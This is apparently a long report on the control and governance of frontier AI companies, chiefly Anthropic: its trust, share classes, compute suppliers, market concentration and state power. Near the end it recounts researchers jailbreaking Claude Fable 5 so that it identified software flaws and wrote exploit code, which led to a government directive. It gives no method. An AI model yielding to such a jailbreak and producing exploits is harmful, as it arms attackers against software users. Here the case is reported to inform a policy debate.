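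*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute commitments had reached $895.4 billion by the time it amended the filing in early November. Lichtenberg adds that Anthropic earned only 11% of its revenue through the cloud providers' marketplaces in 2023, but about 44% between January and September 2026. The providers take a fee and can see Anthropic's pricing. Anthropic warns investors that the providers may prioritize their own compute needs or those of rival developers they have invested in. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission when it opened its inquiry, told Axios that the providers' stakes in AI developers create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

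This gives Google a good deal of influence over Anthropic. It could hold back money, or favour its own models when chips are scarce. But its shares don't give it the power to replace Dario Amodei or order Anthropic to release a model.

### Founders with extra votes

Shares that give founders extra votes are common, and Anthropic's founders adopted them rather late. Mark Zuckerberg controls more than 50% of the votes at Meta with less than 15% of the shares, according to *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026). SpaceX, which owns xAI, gave Elon Musk shares with extra votes before its listing in June 2026.

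Zuckerberg has more control over Meta than Anthropic's founders have over Anthropic. He doesn't need six colleagues to agree with him, and no trust picks most of his board. Other shareholders can complain or sell, but they can't outvote him. Meta also owns much of its computing infrastructure, so cloud providers have less leverage over it. If Zuckerberg stopped publishing open-weight models or delayed a release for a year, he would have to worry about his staff and the share price, but shareholders could not vote him out.

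Such arrangements have become much more common. Lichtenberg cites a count by the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 41% of companies listing in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Investors have opposed these arrangements for years but keep buying the shares. Ritter also found that technology companies with several classes of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years, while those with a single class slightly lagged. Founders of unusually promising companies are in the best position to demand extra votes, so this doesn't show that the votes make companies perform better.

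| Company | Notable shareholders | Who chooses the directors | Other important influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft, about 27%, and the foundation, 26%, in October 2025 | OpenAI Foundation | Microsoft's licence; several compute suppliers; a safety committee that can halt releases |
| Anthropic | Amazon, 14.6%, and Google, 13.4%, both non-voting | The trust chooses four of seven, the founders normally three | Google's and Amazon's funding terms; compute suppliers; cloud marketplaces |
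| Meta | Zuckerberg, under 15% | Zuckerberg, with over half the votes | Chip suppliers |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk | Shareholders, with extra votes for Musk | Chip suppliers |

### Can a mission body resist investors?

OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 but still had to take him back, even though Microsoft had no vote. Sceptics of bodies set up to protect a company's mission therefore have reason to doubt that better voting rules would help, because a board with all the votes can still lose control of the company if the staff are ready to leave and someone else is ready to pay them.

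Anthropic has protected its trust well against shareholders, but less well against its own founders and employees. The trust names four of the board's seven directors. For one of those four seats, if the trust picks a director or removes one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and refer it to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch reporting. Without that seat, the trust has no majority. Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee, which Nasdaq's usual independence rules would not allow. Anthropic is exempt from those rules because the trust controls its board, as KSL notes.

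The employees may be good judges of such a dispute. Many presumably joined because of the mission, and they know more about the models than any shareholder. But employees who own Anthropic shares have a financial interest in the outcome, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

Some people also question how independent the trustees are. Anthropic's founders helped select the first ones, and the trustees now choose their own successors. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". In August 2026 one trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. According to Weinberg and Pau, the trustees are paid hundreds of thousands of dollars a year but receive no shares. They therefore don't profit when the share price rises,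 but they may still want to stay on good terms with the company.

Mowshowitz worries instead that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In late October its members were the head of a global health charity, a national security specialist, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. They are well qualified to notice if the company is badly run, but it is less clear that they would recognise a dangerous model before the executives did, or trust their own judgment if the executives disagreed.

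Even trustees who were sure of themselves could not act quickly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. To stop a release, they would have to persuade the directors to order the executives to stop, or replace enough directors to get a board that would. Frazier saw no explicit requirement in the prospectus that management leave such a decision to the board. By the time the trustees had changed the board, the model might already be in use.

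OpenAI's committee has more direct power because it can halt a release itself. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, and Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, said of people in that position that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to address this by having Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serve only on the foundation's board, and by having Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attend the commercial board without a vote. Aprill also thought the settlement with the attorney general was stronger than an earlier proposal that would have left the non-profit mainly giving out grants. Outsiders can't easily judge how this works in practice, because neither company has to publish much about what its mission body does.

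Defenders of these mission bodies can point out that investors knew about them and bought the shares anyway. Axios had suggested that some investors might value Anthropic less because it is a public benefit corporation. On 17 November the company was planning to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78. A day later Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 and raised the number to 980 million. So a mission body need not deter investors, and the fear that it would had been one of the more practical objections to having one. A less charitable reading of the price is that investors don't expect the trust ever to cost them much.

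A company's legal form can also help its directors put the public ahead of profit. Directors of an ordinary company who gave up a very profitable product for the public's sake could expect shareholders to sue. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more protection, because the law requires them to consider people other than shareholders. This protection allows them to be cautious, but the legal form does little to make them act cautiously.

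Anthropic's cash also gives the trust some freedom to act. Mowshowitz calculated that the company had $131 billion on hand before the listing, so it would not immediately need to ask investors for money if the trustees did something unpopular. But that is far less than the $895 billion it has committed to spend on compute, even if it has years to pay. Anthropic plans to cover most of that spending from revenue, and a long delay to a new model would reduce revenue while much of the bill stayed the same. It could also lose some of the $30 billion if it missed the targets in Google's contract.

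A mission body with these powers can probably resist shareholders who want to vote it out or sue it. It is much less likely to hold out if the company runs short of money or the staff decide to leave. OpenAI's safety committee looks better equipped to stop a particular release, while Anthropic's trust is better protected from large investors, who have no votes to use against it.

### Why "privately controlled" and "owned by Big Tech" are different claims

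In this report, a company is "privately controlled" if the people who make its decisions don't answer to voters or a government. "Private" can also mean that a company's shares aren't on the stock market, and Anthropic stopped being private in that sense in November 2026. Anyone with a brokerage account can now buy its shares, but the state doesn't own the company, and its founders and trustees still choose every director.

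By that standard, all four companies in the table are privately controlled, but Big Tech's role in them varies widely. Meta is itself a Big Tech company, and one man controls it. SpaceX's founder also has extra votes, but the company is not Big Tech, and it competes with the big cloud providers to supply Anthropic. Amazon and Google own a large part of Anthropic but can't vote their shares. Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI, but OpenAI's foundation appoints the board.

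Kak, West and Whittaker have good evidence if "owned by Big Tech" means that the large technology companies collect much of the profit, supply much of the compute and stand between AI developers and many of their customers. Shareholdings and voting rights are evidence against the stronger claim that these companies decide what OpenAI and Anthropic build, so that claim has to rest on contracts and supply. The claim that a few people hold power nobody outside can check doesn't depend on Big Tech, and would still be true of Anthropic if Amazon and Google had never invested.

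A company can also own an AI model without fully controlling it. Google owns DeepMind outright. If a law required a regulator's approval before Google could release a frontier model, Google would still own the model but would no longer have the final say over its release.

If a court made Amazon and Google sell their stakes in Anthropic, the new owners would get votes, because Class N shares generally turn into voting Class A shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. But all the Class A shares together can never have more than 49.9% of the general vote, and the sale would not change how much control the founders and the trust have. It would remove a conflict of interest that worries regulators, though Amazon and Google would still have their contracts to supply Anthropic with compute.

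## How concentrated the industry is and whether that will last

An AI company's founders and trustees have less power over everyone else if customers can easily switch to a similar model from another company. How easily they can switch depends partly on how concentrated the industry is. The markets for AI chips and cloud compute are highly concentrated. The market for models is probably less concentrated than it was in 2023, but it is unclear whether it will end up with two developers or twenty.

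### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure is market share, which is one company's sales, capacity or users divided by the total. Lists of shares are hard to compare across markets, so competition authorities often use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). They square each company's percentage share and add up the results. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and a market of ten equal companies scores 1,000. Squaring gives large companies extra weight, so a 60% share adds 3,600 points while a 6% share adds only 36. The 2023 US merger guidelines class a market as highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800.

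Voronoi, a data graphics site, gives AI chip shipments for the last quarter of 2025 in "H100 equivalents", which express each chip's peak speed as a number of Nvidia's H100 chips.

| Chip designer | Shipments (H100 equivalents) | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% | 4,290 |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% | 467 |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% | 25 |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% | 24 |
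| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% | 8 |
| **HHI** | | | **about 4,800** |

The table leaves out smaller designers, which makes the index slightly too high, but Epoch AI estimates that these five account for the large majority of the world's AI compute. Deciding what counts as the market is a bigger difficulty. Google and Amazon put most of their chips in their own data centres instead of selling them, so someone who wants to buy chips outright might exclude both companies. That would put Nvidia's share at about 89% and the HHI at roughly 8,000.

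The choice of market also affects comparisons over time. *Concentrating Intelligence*, an economics working paper (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), cites an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors in early 2024. That market excludes Google's chips, so a lower share in a later estimate that includes them does not mean that Nvidia lost a third of its customers.

Even a well-measured HHI does not measure market power. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's point that a market can become concentrated because efficient companies win customers. A company with a large market share might still have to keep its prices low if its customers could leave.

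### Chips, cloud and models

Nvidia's share of AI computing power has held up fairly well. In November 2026, *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (Hindustan Times, 2026) still put it at about three-fifths. *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) describes the company's dominance spreading from training models to running them, the part of the business that brings in revenue.

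Google is the most serious challenger. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, doubled its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100 equivalents. That is about twice the table's figure for Google's chips, which is from three quarters earlier.

Nvidia's largest customers are also trying to reduce their dependence on it. According to *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026), $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue in the latest quarter came from very large cloud and platform companies that are designing replacements for its chips. The rest came from AI developers and "neoclouds", newer companies that specialise in renting out AI compute. These customers don't build competing chips, but many need Nvidia's help with financing, and Nvidia has been tightening the terms.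 Earlier in the supply chain, TSMC makes almost every leading chip, so the HHI, a measure of market concentration, must be close to its maximum of 10,000.

Three companies control roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud computing capacity, according to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026). If the three were the same size, they would contribute about 1,480 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) of market concentration, and any inequality between them raises the figure. The two-thirds figure includes ordinary computing, such as hosting websites. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and that Google owned the most. The list includes Meta, which is not one of the big cloud providers, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, which own very little of the hardware they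 use.

So ownership of compute became more concentrated over those two years, while AI developers spread their orders among more suppliers. Both can happen because a developer that moves some of its work from Microsoft to Amazon has more choice, but the same five companies still own the chips. The figures stop before 2026, when SpaceX became a large supplier. SpaceX now has the world's largest AI data centre.

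Shares of model revenue are harder to work out because Google, Meta and Microsoft earn theirs inside much larger businesses. Korinek and Vipra put OpenAI's share of spending on generative AI at the end of 2023 at 39%, Microsoft's at 30% and Google's at 7%. Those three shares alone give an HHI of about 2,470. But Microsoft was selling OpenAI's models, and counting the two as one company raises the HHI to about 4,810. The lower figure is the right one for measuring who gets customers' money, and the higher one for measuring whose models they use.

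No developer now has the kind of lead in capability that OpenAI had in September 2023, when Korinek and Vipra wrote their first draft and GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. They had to revise their description for the November 2024 version because 16 developers by then had models that beat the original GPT-4. Two years later, the top two models on Epoch AI's capability index came from different companies, Anthropic and OpenAI.

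Closed models, which customers can reach only through their developer or a cloud provider, account for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, according to researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech cited by Brookings. By these figures, closed models earn about six times as much as open-weight models for the same amount of use.

### How many companies the market can pay for

Training a frontier model costs about the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Each company has to recover that cost from its share of the market, which limits how many companies can survive. A standard economic model gives a rough estimate of the limit.

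Suppose customers spend a total of S a year on frontier models whatever the price, so halving the price doubles the amount they buy (unit-elastic demand). Each company pays an entry cost F every year to keep a frontier model on the market, plus c for each unit of use. The companies decide how much capacity to offer, and the price P settles at the level where customers buy all of it. This model, called Cournot competition, suits an industry in which companies order data centres years ahead.

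If there are n identical companies, each has revenue of S/n. A company that sells one more unit gains P, but it also pushes the price down a little on everything else it sells, which costs it P/n. It stops expanding when the net gain, P(1 − 1/n), equals the unit cost c. Rearranging gives a profit margin of 1/n, so five companies each keep a fifth of their revenue after the cost of serving customers, and two companies each keep half. Each company's profit before paying F is its revenue times its margin, or S/n². New companies can break even until that falls to F, which happens when

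n = √(S/F).

In a hypothetical market where S is $400 billion and F is $16 billion, S/F is 25 and the market supports five companies. Each has $80 billion in revenue and keeps a fifth of it, $16 billion, which exactly covers the entry cost. If F rises fourfold to $64 billion, the formula gives 2.5, so there is room for only two companies. Each makes $100 billion before paying F, but if a third joined, each would make about $44 billion, less than F, and lose money. Customers would pay twice the unit cost with two companies, up from 1.25 times with five.

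But the number of companies stays the same if revenue (S) grows as fast as the entry cost (F). With $1,600 billion in revenue and an entry cost of $64 billion, the market again supports five companies. Rising costs alone therefore don't imply fewer developers, although people often argue as if they did.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year, and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI's revenue rose roughly tenfold between 2023 and 2025, or a little over threefold a year. If that is typical of the industry, revenue has roughly kept pace with costs. The comparison is crude because much of the compute is used to serve customers, which is not a cost of entering the market, and because it uses one company's revenue to represent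 the whole market's.

The model also assumes fairly gentle competition. If companies with near-identical products compete on price instead of capacity, which economists call Bertrand competition, each has a reason to undercut the others until the price reaches the unit cost. That price leaves nothing to pay for training, so in the long run only one company can cover its costs. Customers benefit from the low prices at first but may have fewer companies to choose from later.

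The leading developers also drive up F by spending more on frontier models to get ahead of each other, and they can afford to spend more as the market grows. If they put most of any extra revenue into larger training runs, F will rise along with S, and the number of companies will stay small however large the market becomes.

### What Korinek and Vipra expect

Korinek and Vipra reach a similar view of costs from a closer look at the industry. A developer pays a large fixed cost to train a general model, a smaller one to adapt it to each kind of work, and comparatively little to answer each request. The same model can check computer code and plan a holiday, so a company can spread the cost of training it over many markets. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the compute used for frontier models had grown 4.1-fold a year over 15 years, while spending on it had grown about threefold a year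 as chips got cheaper.

Korinek and Vipra nevertheless found very strong competition. In November 2024, users preferred OpenAI's top model to Google's in only about 55% of direct comparisons, and to fourth-placed Anthropic's in about 58%. All four leading developers had released or updated their top model within the previous three months. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating text by 92% in under 20 months, and observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running the models. Korinek and Vipra describe this as close to Bertrand competition.

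Korinek and Vipra worry that competition in AI might not last. Many digital platforms also went through years of losses and crowded competition before one or two companies took over the market and began to charge monopoly prices, a process economists call tipping. Korinek and Vipra find some of the same forces in AI. Economies of scale are at least as large as they were for platforms, and users are slow to switch. But network effects are much weaker, because a ChatGPT user gains little when a friend joins. User data helps to improve models, but it isn't the main source of improvement, and companies that lag behind can catch up if extra data soon stops making much difference.

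They also argue that AI developers have an advantage platforms never had, because a developer with the best model can use it to build the next one and pull further ahead of its rivals. They cited Google's statement that AI was writing more than a quarter of its new code, and the share at leading developers is much higher now. No company has visibly pulled away, which suggests that this feedback isn't yet strong enough to tip the market. But released models may understate the gap, because a developer can use a stronger model internally before selling it.

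Korinek and Vipra expect rising costs to push the industry towards natural monopoly, in which a single company can serve the market more cheaply than several. They expect market growth to push the other way, and they don't claim to know which will be stronger. They think rising costs were an important reason Inflection, Adept and Character.ai stopped being independent developers.

They also worry about vertical integration, in which one company owns or controls several stages of production. A cloud provider with its own models could deny compute to rival developers or charge them more for it. But integration can also lower prices, because a company that makes its own chips doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin. Google's AI chips make it a stronger rival to Nvidia, but also a more worrying supplier to Anthropic.

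### Why a lead may be hard to keep

A company can charge monopoly prices only while nobody else offers something similar, and in AI that has rarely been long. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests in mathematics, science and games at different dates. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

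*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other studies that found prices falling from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. Even a threefold annual drop is fast by the standards of almost any other product.

The timing of the price declines suggests that competition is part of the explanation. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level of performance falls by 66% a quarter just after that level first appears, and by 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that a developer can briefly charge a premium until rivals and better technology remove it. Cheaper technology would lower prices even under a monopoly, however, and in the 2025 example OpenAI was undercutting its own prices. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that AI companies also sell at a loss with investors' money. If so, some of the decline could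 reverse when the money runs out.

Open-weight models add to the competitive pressure. Epoch AI estimates that the best ones that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, which suggests that a developer can't rely for long on income from a model that has stopped improving. The strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot. Many companies can host the same model, and they compete on price without having paid to train it.

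Korinek and Vipra explain why Meta gave away such expensive models. It earned its money from advertising, so free models didn't cut into its main business, and its first Llama model was too far behind the frontier to attract many paying customers. Open-weight models are therefore a natural strategy for a company trying to catch up, but they are a slightly unreliable check on the leaders, because a company that catches up has less reason to keep giving its models away.

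Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks the threat from open models is smaller than it looks, because the leading developers are also cutting the cost of any given level of performance. An open model that matches last year's frontier model has to compete with this year's small, cheap model from the same developer. So far, open models have taken a fair amount of usage but very little revenue. This fits Tabarrok's view, and also Brookings' explanation that customers build their software around one developer's model and find it costly to switch.

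The threat of new competitors may still hold prices down. In a contestable market, new companies can enter easily enough that the leaders keep prices low to avoid attracting them. Korinek and Vipra call the frontier contestable "for someone willing to spend the requisite amounts", and give the example of Musk's xAI, which had one of the world's three best models within 17 months of its founding. Few people could do the same, but entry is less risky than its cost suggests, because a newcomer whose models disappoint can rent out its data centres. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, is renting data centres to Anthropic on a very large scale.

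The two sides are partly talking about different products. Matching what a frontier model could do a year ago gets cheaper every month, while building the best model gets more expensive. A company that wants to summarise its customers' emails will soon have dozens of suppliers, if it doesn't already. A government worried about AI-designed weapons, or a laboratory that needs the best available model for its research, has to deal with the few developers at the frontier. Falling prices are a good reason to doubt that a few companies will overcharge for ordinary AI, but they do much less to address the fear that a few companies will decide what the most powerful systems do.

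### Gahntz's four scenarios

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four scenarios for how concentrated the industry will be, depending on how interchangeable models become and how much money it takes to build a competitive one.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Cost of building one | Who does well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Companies that make applications or already reach many customers |
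| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Owners of infrastructure |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only for general use | Low | Companies with their own data on a particular field |
| Big AI | No | High | A few frontier developers and Big Tech |

Gahntz named Generic AI after medicines whose patents have expired, and Brent Crude AI after a benchmark grade of oil, which is much the same whoever produces it but takes an enormous company to drill. In Specialized Frontiers, a hospital group or a machine manufacturer might do better than a general developer because it has records that nobody else can train on. Gahntz thinks only Big AI would justify the frontier developers' current valuations, because only in that scenario can they expect the profits of an oligopoly, a market with a few dominant sellers.

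The evidence on cost favours the two expensive scenarios. West (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee in June that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to spend about $700 billion that year. They had spent $130.65 billion on data centres in the first quarter, 71% more than a year earlier. Most of this spending pays for serving customers as well as training, but a developer that wants to stay at the frontier needs some of it.

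It is less clear whether models are interchangeable. The leading models have similar scores and their leads are short, which points to Brent Crude AI. But customers pay 96% of the money to closed developers even though free models are available, so they must think the closed models are better or find it hard to switch. The industry of late 2026 looks like something between Brent Crude AI and Big AI. A new training method that needed a tenth of the compute could change that quickly, unless the leaders used it to train models ten times as large.

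All four of Gahntz's scenarios carry a risk of excessive concentration, and in all four the suppliers of chips and compute do well. Kak, West and Whittaker's 2023 essay may have been too confident that start-ups could not make money from models, but its claim about who profits from the infrastructure holds even if models become cheap and plentiful. Cheap models would move much of the problem of private power to the companies that own the data centres, rather than remove it.

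### What a crash would do

The industry might also reach one of these outcomes suddenly. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026), who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, warns that a bust like past railway busts could let the dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Blakeley (2026), in *When the AI Bubble Bursts, Big Tech Will Be Scarier Than Ever*, also expects Big Tech to gain from a crash.

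The United States had three railway booms and busts between 1869 and 1896 (Fortune, 2026). In the most dramatic, investment peaked in the early 1870s at $400 million a year, nearly 5% of GDP. The $700 billion that the four technology companies expected to spend in 2026 is a little over 2% of American GDP, although some of it goes abroad and other companies are also spending heavily.

Under the fixed-cost model, a crash might leave fewer companies. If annual revenue in the invented example fell from $400 billion to $200 billion and the entry cost stayed at $16 billion, the market would support three companies instead of five. A company that has already paid for its data centres will keep running them as long as sales cover the running costs, so the first to fail would be those with large debts or fixed contracts and no other income, not necessarily those with the worst products. Google could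 cover a bad year in AI with income from advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such business, and both have promised to buy compute for years ahead. A rich competitor could then buy a failing developer or hire its staff, as Microsoft did with Inflection.

This argument depends on the largest companies staying rich. Fortune notes that investors used to be reassured that Big Tech was paying for the boom out of its profits. But West cites a Morgan Stanley projection that these companies will spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 and generate only half that in cash. If they have borrowed the difference, they may be selling assets when the crash comes instead of buying them.

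*What will an AI crash look like?* (Nandlall, 2026) compares the AI boom to the laying of fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s and suggests that a bust could let utilities and infrastructure funds buy assets cheaply. These owners would have no models of their own to favour and would presumably rent to anyone, which would make it easier for new developers to start. The comparison fits buildings and power connections better than chips. Fibre laid in 1999 could carry traffic for decades, but within a few years chips from 2026 will be poorly suited to training frontier models, so new developers would have to use them quickly.

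## The argument that AI companies hold power once reserved for states

A government can in principle overrule AI companies, however few there are and whoever owns their data centres, but Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman argued in *The AI power paradox* that most governments would fail to do so. They thought AI companies had begun to hold powers once held by states, including the power to decide who gets a technology with military uses. Bremmer calls such a world a "technopolar" order, which he had contrasted in *Big Tech's big challenge to the global order* (2021) with unipolar, bipolar and multipolar worlds, where the great powers are all countries.

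### Why governments were expected to lose

The argument begins with the fact that AI develops much faster than parliaments legislate. Bremmer and Suleyman point out that OpenAI's first large language model had 117 million parameters in 2018, and that people believed GPT-4, five years later, had over a trillion. The European Union took a decade or more to bring in its main rules for internet platforms, and its AI Act, still a draft when their essay appeared, would not apply in full until 2026. Bremmer and Suleyman expected AI models to have advanced beyond recognition by then. The paradox in their title is that, in their view, AI becomes harder to govern as it advances, because cheap versions of recent systems spread while legislators are still discussing the originals.

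Outside China, a handful of companies decide what AI models can do, who can use them, and how and where. (China's government has made technology companies part of the state apparatus.) They also guard their algorithms and compute, so Bremmer and Suleyman think that only these companies understand most of what they are building. Regulators who want to know whether a model is dangerous therefore have to start by asking the companies that sell it.

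Bremmer and Suleyman conclude that these companies' decisions will largely determine AI's course for at least the next few years, "regardless of what policymakers in Brussels or Washington do".

Bremmer and Suleyman's conclusion doesn't quite follow, because their premises are about writing rules and understanding technology, while the conclusion is about control of every kind. A government that is too slow to write good rules for AI, and doesn't really understand it, might still be able to order a company to switch a model off. Their conclusion therefore also requires governments to be unwilling to give such orders. They attribute this unwillingness to Washington and Beijing each fearing falling behind the other more than they fear the technology. But they also concede that governments managed to regulate internet platforms once they had the political will, so the argument depends more on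 a forecast about politics than it first appears to.

### If the power scatters instead

Bremmer and Suleyman thought many smaller developers might overtake the few leading companies, because AI models are cheap to copy and open-source teams were improving quickly. Meta's first Llama model had leaked onto the internet within days of its debut in March 2023, and open-source teams had matched GPT-3 within three years, using models less than a sixtieth of its size. Whether or not the leading companies kept their lead, they wrote, "the AI revolution will take place outside government".

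Governments would find it almost impossible to supervise ten thousand anonymous developers. Five companies with known addresses, large American data centres and shareholders to worry about are far easier to regulate. If the companies keep their lead, that is a reason to expect governments to have more control, provided they want it.

As of late 2026, a few companies build the best models, and weaker open-weight models follow within about a year, sooner than the two or three years Bremmer and Suleyman had guessed.

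### Technoprudentialism

Bremmer and Suleyman propose "technoprudentialism", modeled on macroprudential policy in banking. Under that policy, which grew out of financial crises, regulators watch for dangers to the whole financial system as well as to single banks. Technoprudentialism would identify and reduce the risks AI poses to global stability without stifling innovation.

They want it to follow five principles. It should be precautionary, which means preventing harm before it happens and making developers show that their systems are reasonably safe. It should be agile enough to change as AI changes. It should be inclusive, with companies, scientists, trade unions and others taking part alongside governments. It should be impermeable, covering every country and every stage of the supply chain from chips to users, because one badly governed company or country could cause a disaster. And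 it should be targeted, since voluntary guidance might be enough for some risks while others need strict enforcement.

Satisfying all five at once would be difficult. A rule that binds every country requires long negotiations, and nobody will want to reopen them every six months because a new model has come out. Agility and impermeability therefore conflict, and the essay says little about which should take priority.

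Three new regimes would put the principles into practice.

| Proposed regime | Existing model | Main job |
|---|---|---|
| A global scientific body | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Assess what AI can do and what risks it poses |
| An arrangement to prevent an arms race, chiefly between the United States and China | Arms control | Limit the spread of dangerous systems, with a third party monitoring chips and data centres |
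| A Geotechnology Stability Board | The Financial Stability Board | Prevent and respond to AI crises, and deal directly with the largest companies |

The stability board would have the most unusual powers. If someone uploaded an extremely dangerous open model, the board could take it down or tell national authorities to do so, and Bremmer and Suleyman accept that this would involve some online censorship. The board would also have to act very quickly, because deleting the original upload doesn't remove copies that other people have already downloaded.

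### Should companies sit at the table?

The most disputable part of the plan is the role it gives AI companies. Bremmer and Suleyman want them to attend international summits and sign any agreements on AI. The companies would have fewer rights than states, which would keep a final veto and decide some questions alone. But Bremmer and Suleyman think that rules drawn up without the people who control AI are bound to fail, and that companies which help write the rules early are less likely to need harsh treatment later.

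An obvious objection is that companies would get a seat in the negotiations because they are hard to restrain, and would then help decide how much to restrain them. Bremmer and Suleyman admit that the companies' authority doesn't come from democracy, a social contract or the provision of public goods. Much of the evidence in the negotiations would also come from the companies, since they know most about their own models. Bremmer and Suleyman warn governments to guard against regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. Their main safeguard is a veto, which lets a government reject a bad proposal but doesn't help if the companies have persuaded everyone not to make a good one.

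A seat can also outlast the reason for it, as Inflection's would have done once Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of its staff.

Governments probably can't regulate AI without talking to the companies, and a company may be more likely to keep an agreement it has signed. But companies can do both without being members of the bodies that govern AI. The Financial Stability Board, which Bremmer and Suleyman take as a model, consists of central bankers, finance ministries and regulators. They deal constantly with large banks, but the banks aren't members.

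### Nineteen days without Fable

The best test so far of whether companies set AI's course regardless of Washington came in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two models. Claude Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, was the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards. A week before the release, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for developers to show powerful models to the government before releasing them.

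Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, mostly from unnamed sources. On Thursday evening Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and suppliers, called administration officials about a report by its researchers. They had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning. The administration spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. According to a source at the company, officials called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down both models, without describing the threat in any detail. Anthropic did not take them down.

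Anthropic received a directive from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged on, so it withdrew both models from everyone by about 10 p.m. What was formally an export restriction had in practice recalled a commercial product from hundreds of millions of people.

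The administration and Anthropic disagree about whether the order was justified. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the administration's request to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model (Fortune, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). A senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (quoted in IAPP, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). Anthropic replied that it had seen evidence only of a narrow jailbreak that exposed minor, already known flaws.

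Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the same exploit task to several weaker models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them completed it. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in that result. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

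The government's reasons may have been broader than the jailbreak. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, says the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Amodei about the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could get the models. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* links the decision to a suspicion that a Chinese organisation had already gained access to Mythos. An export control makes more sense as a response to that suspicion than to a jailbreak that anyone, American or foreign, could use.

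The order's legal basis was uncertain. Lutnick relied on a power over emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the department had never used, an expert told Reuters. Other specialists doubted that the power applied, because customers use a model like Fable remotely, and export rules don't cover remote access. Anthropic complied the same evening, so the order took effect despite these doubts.

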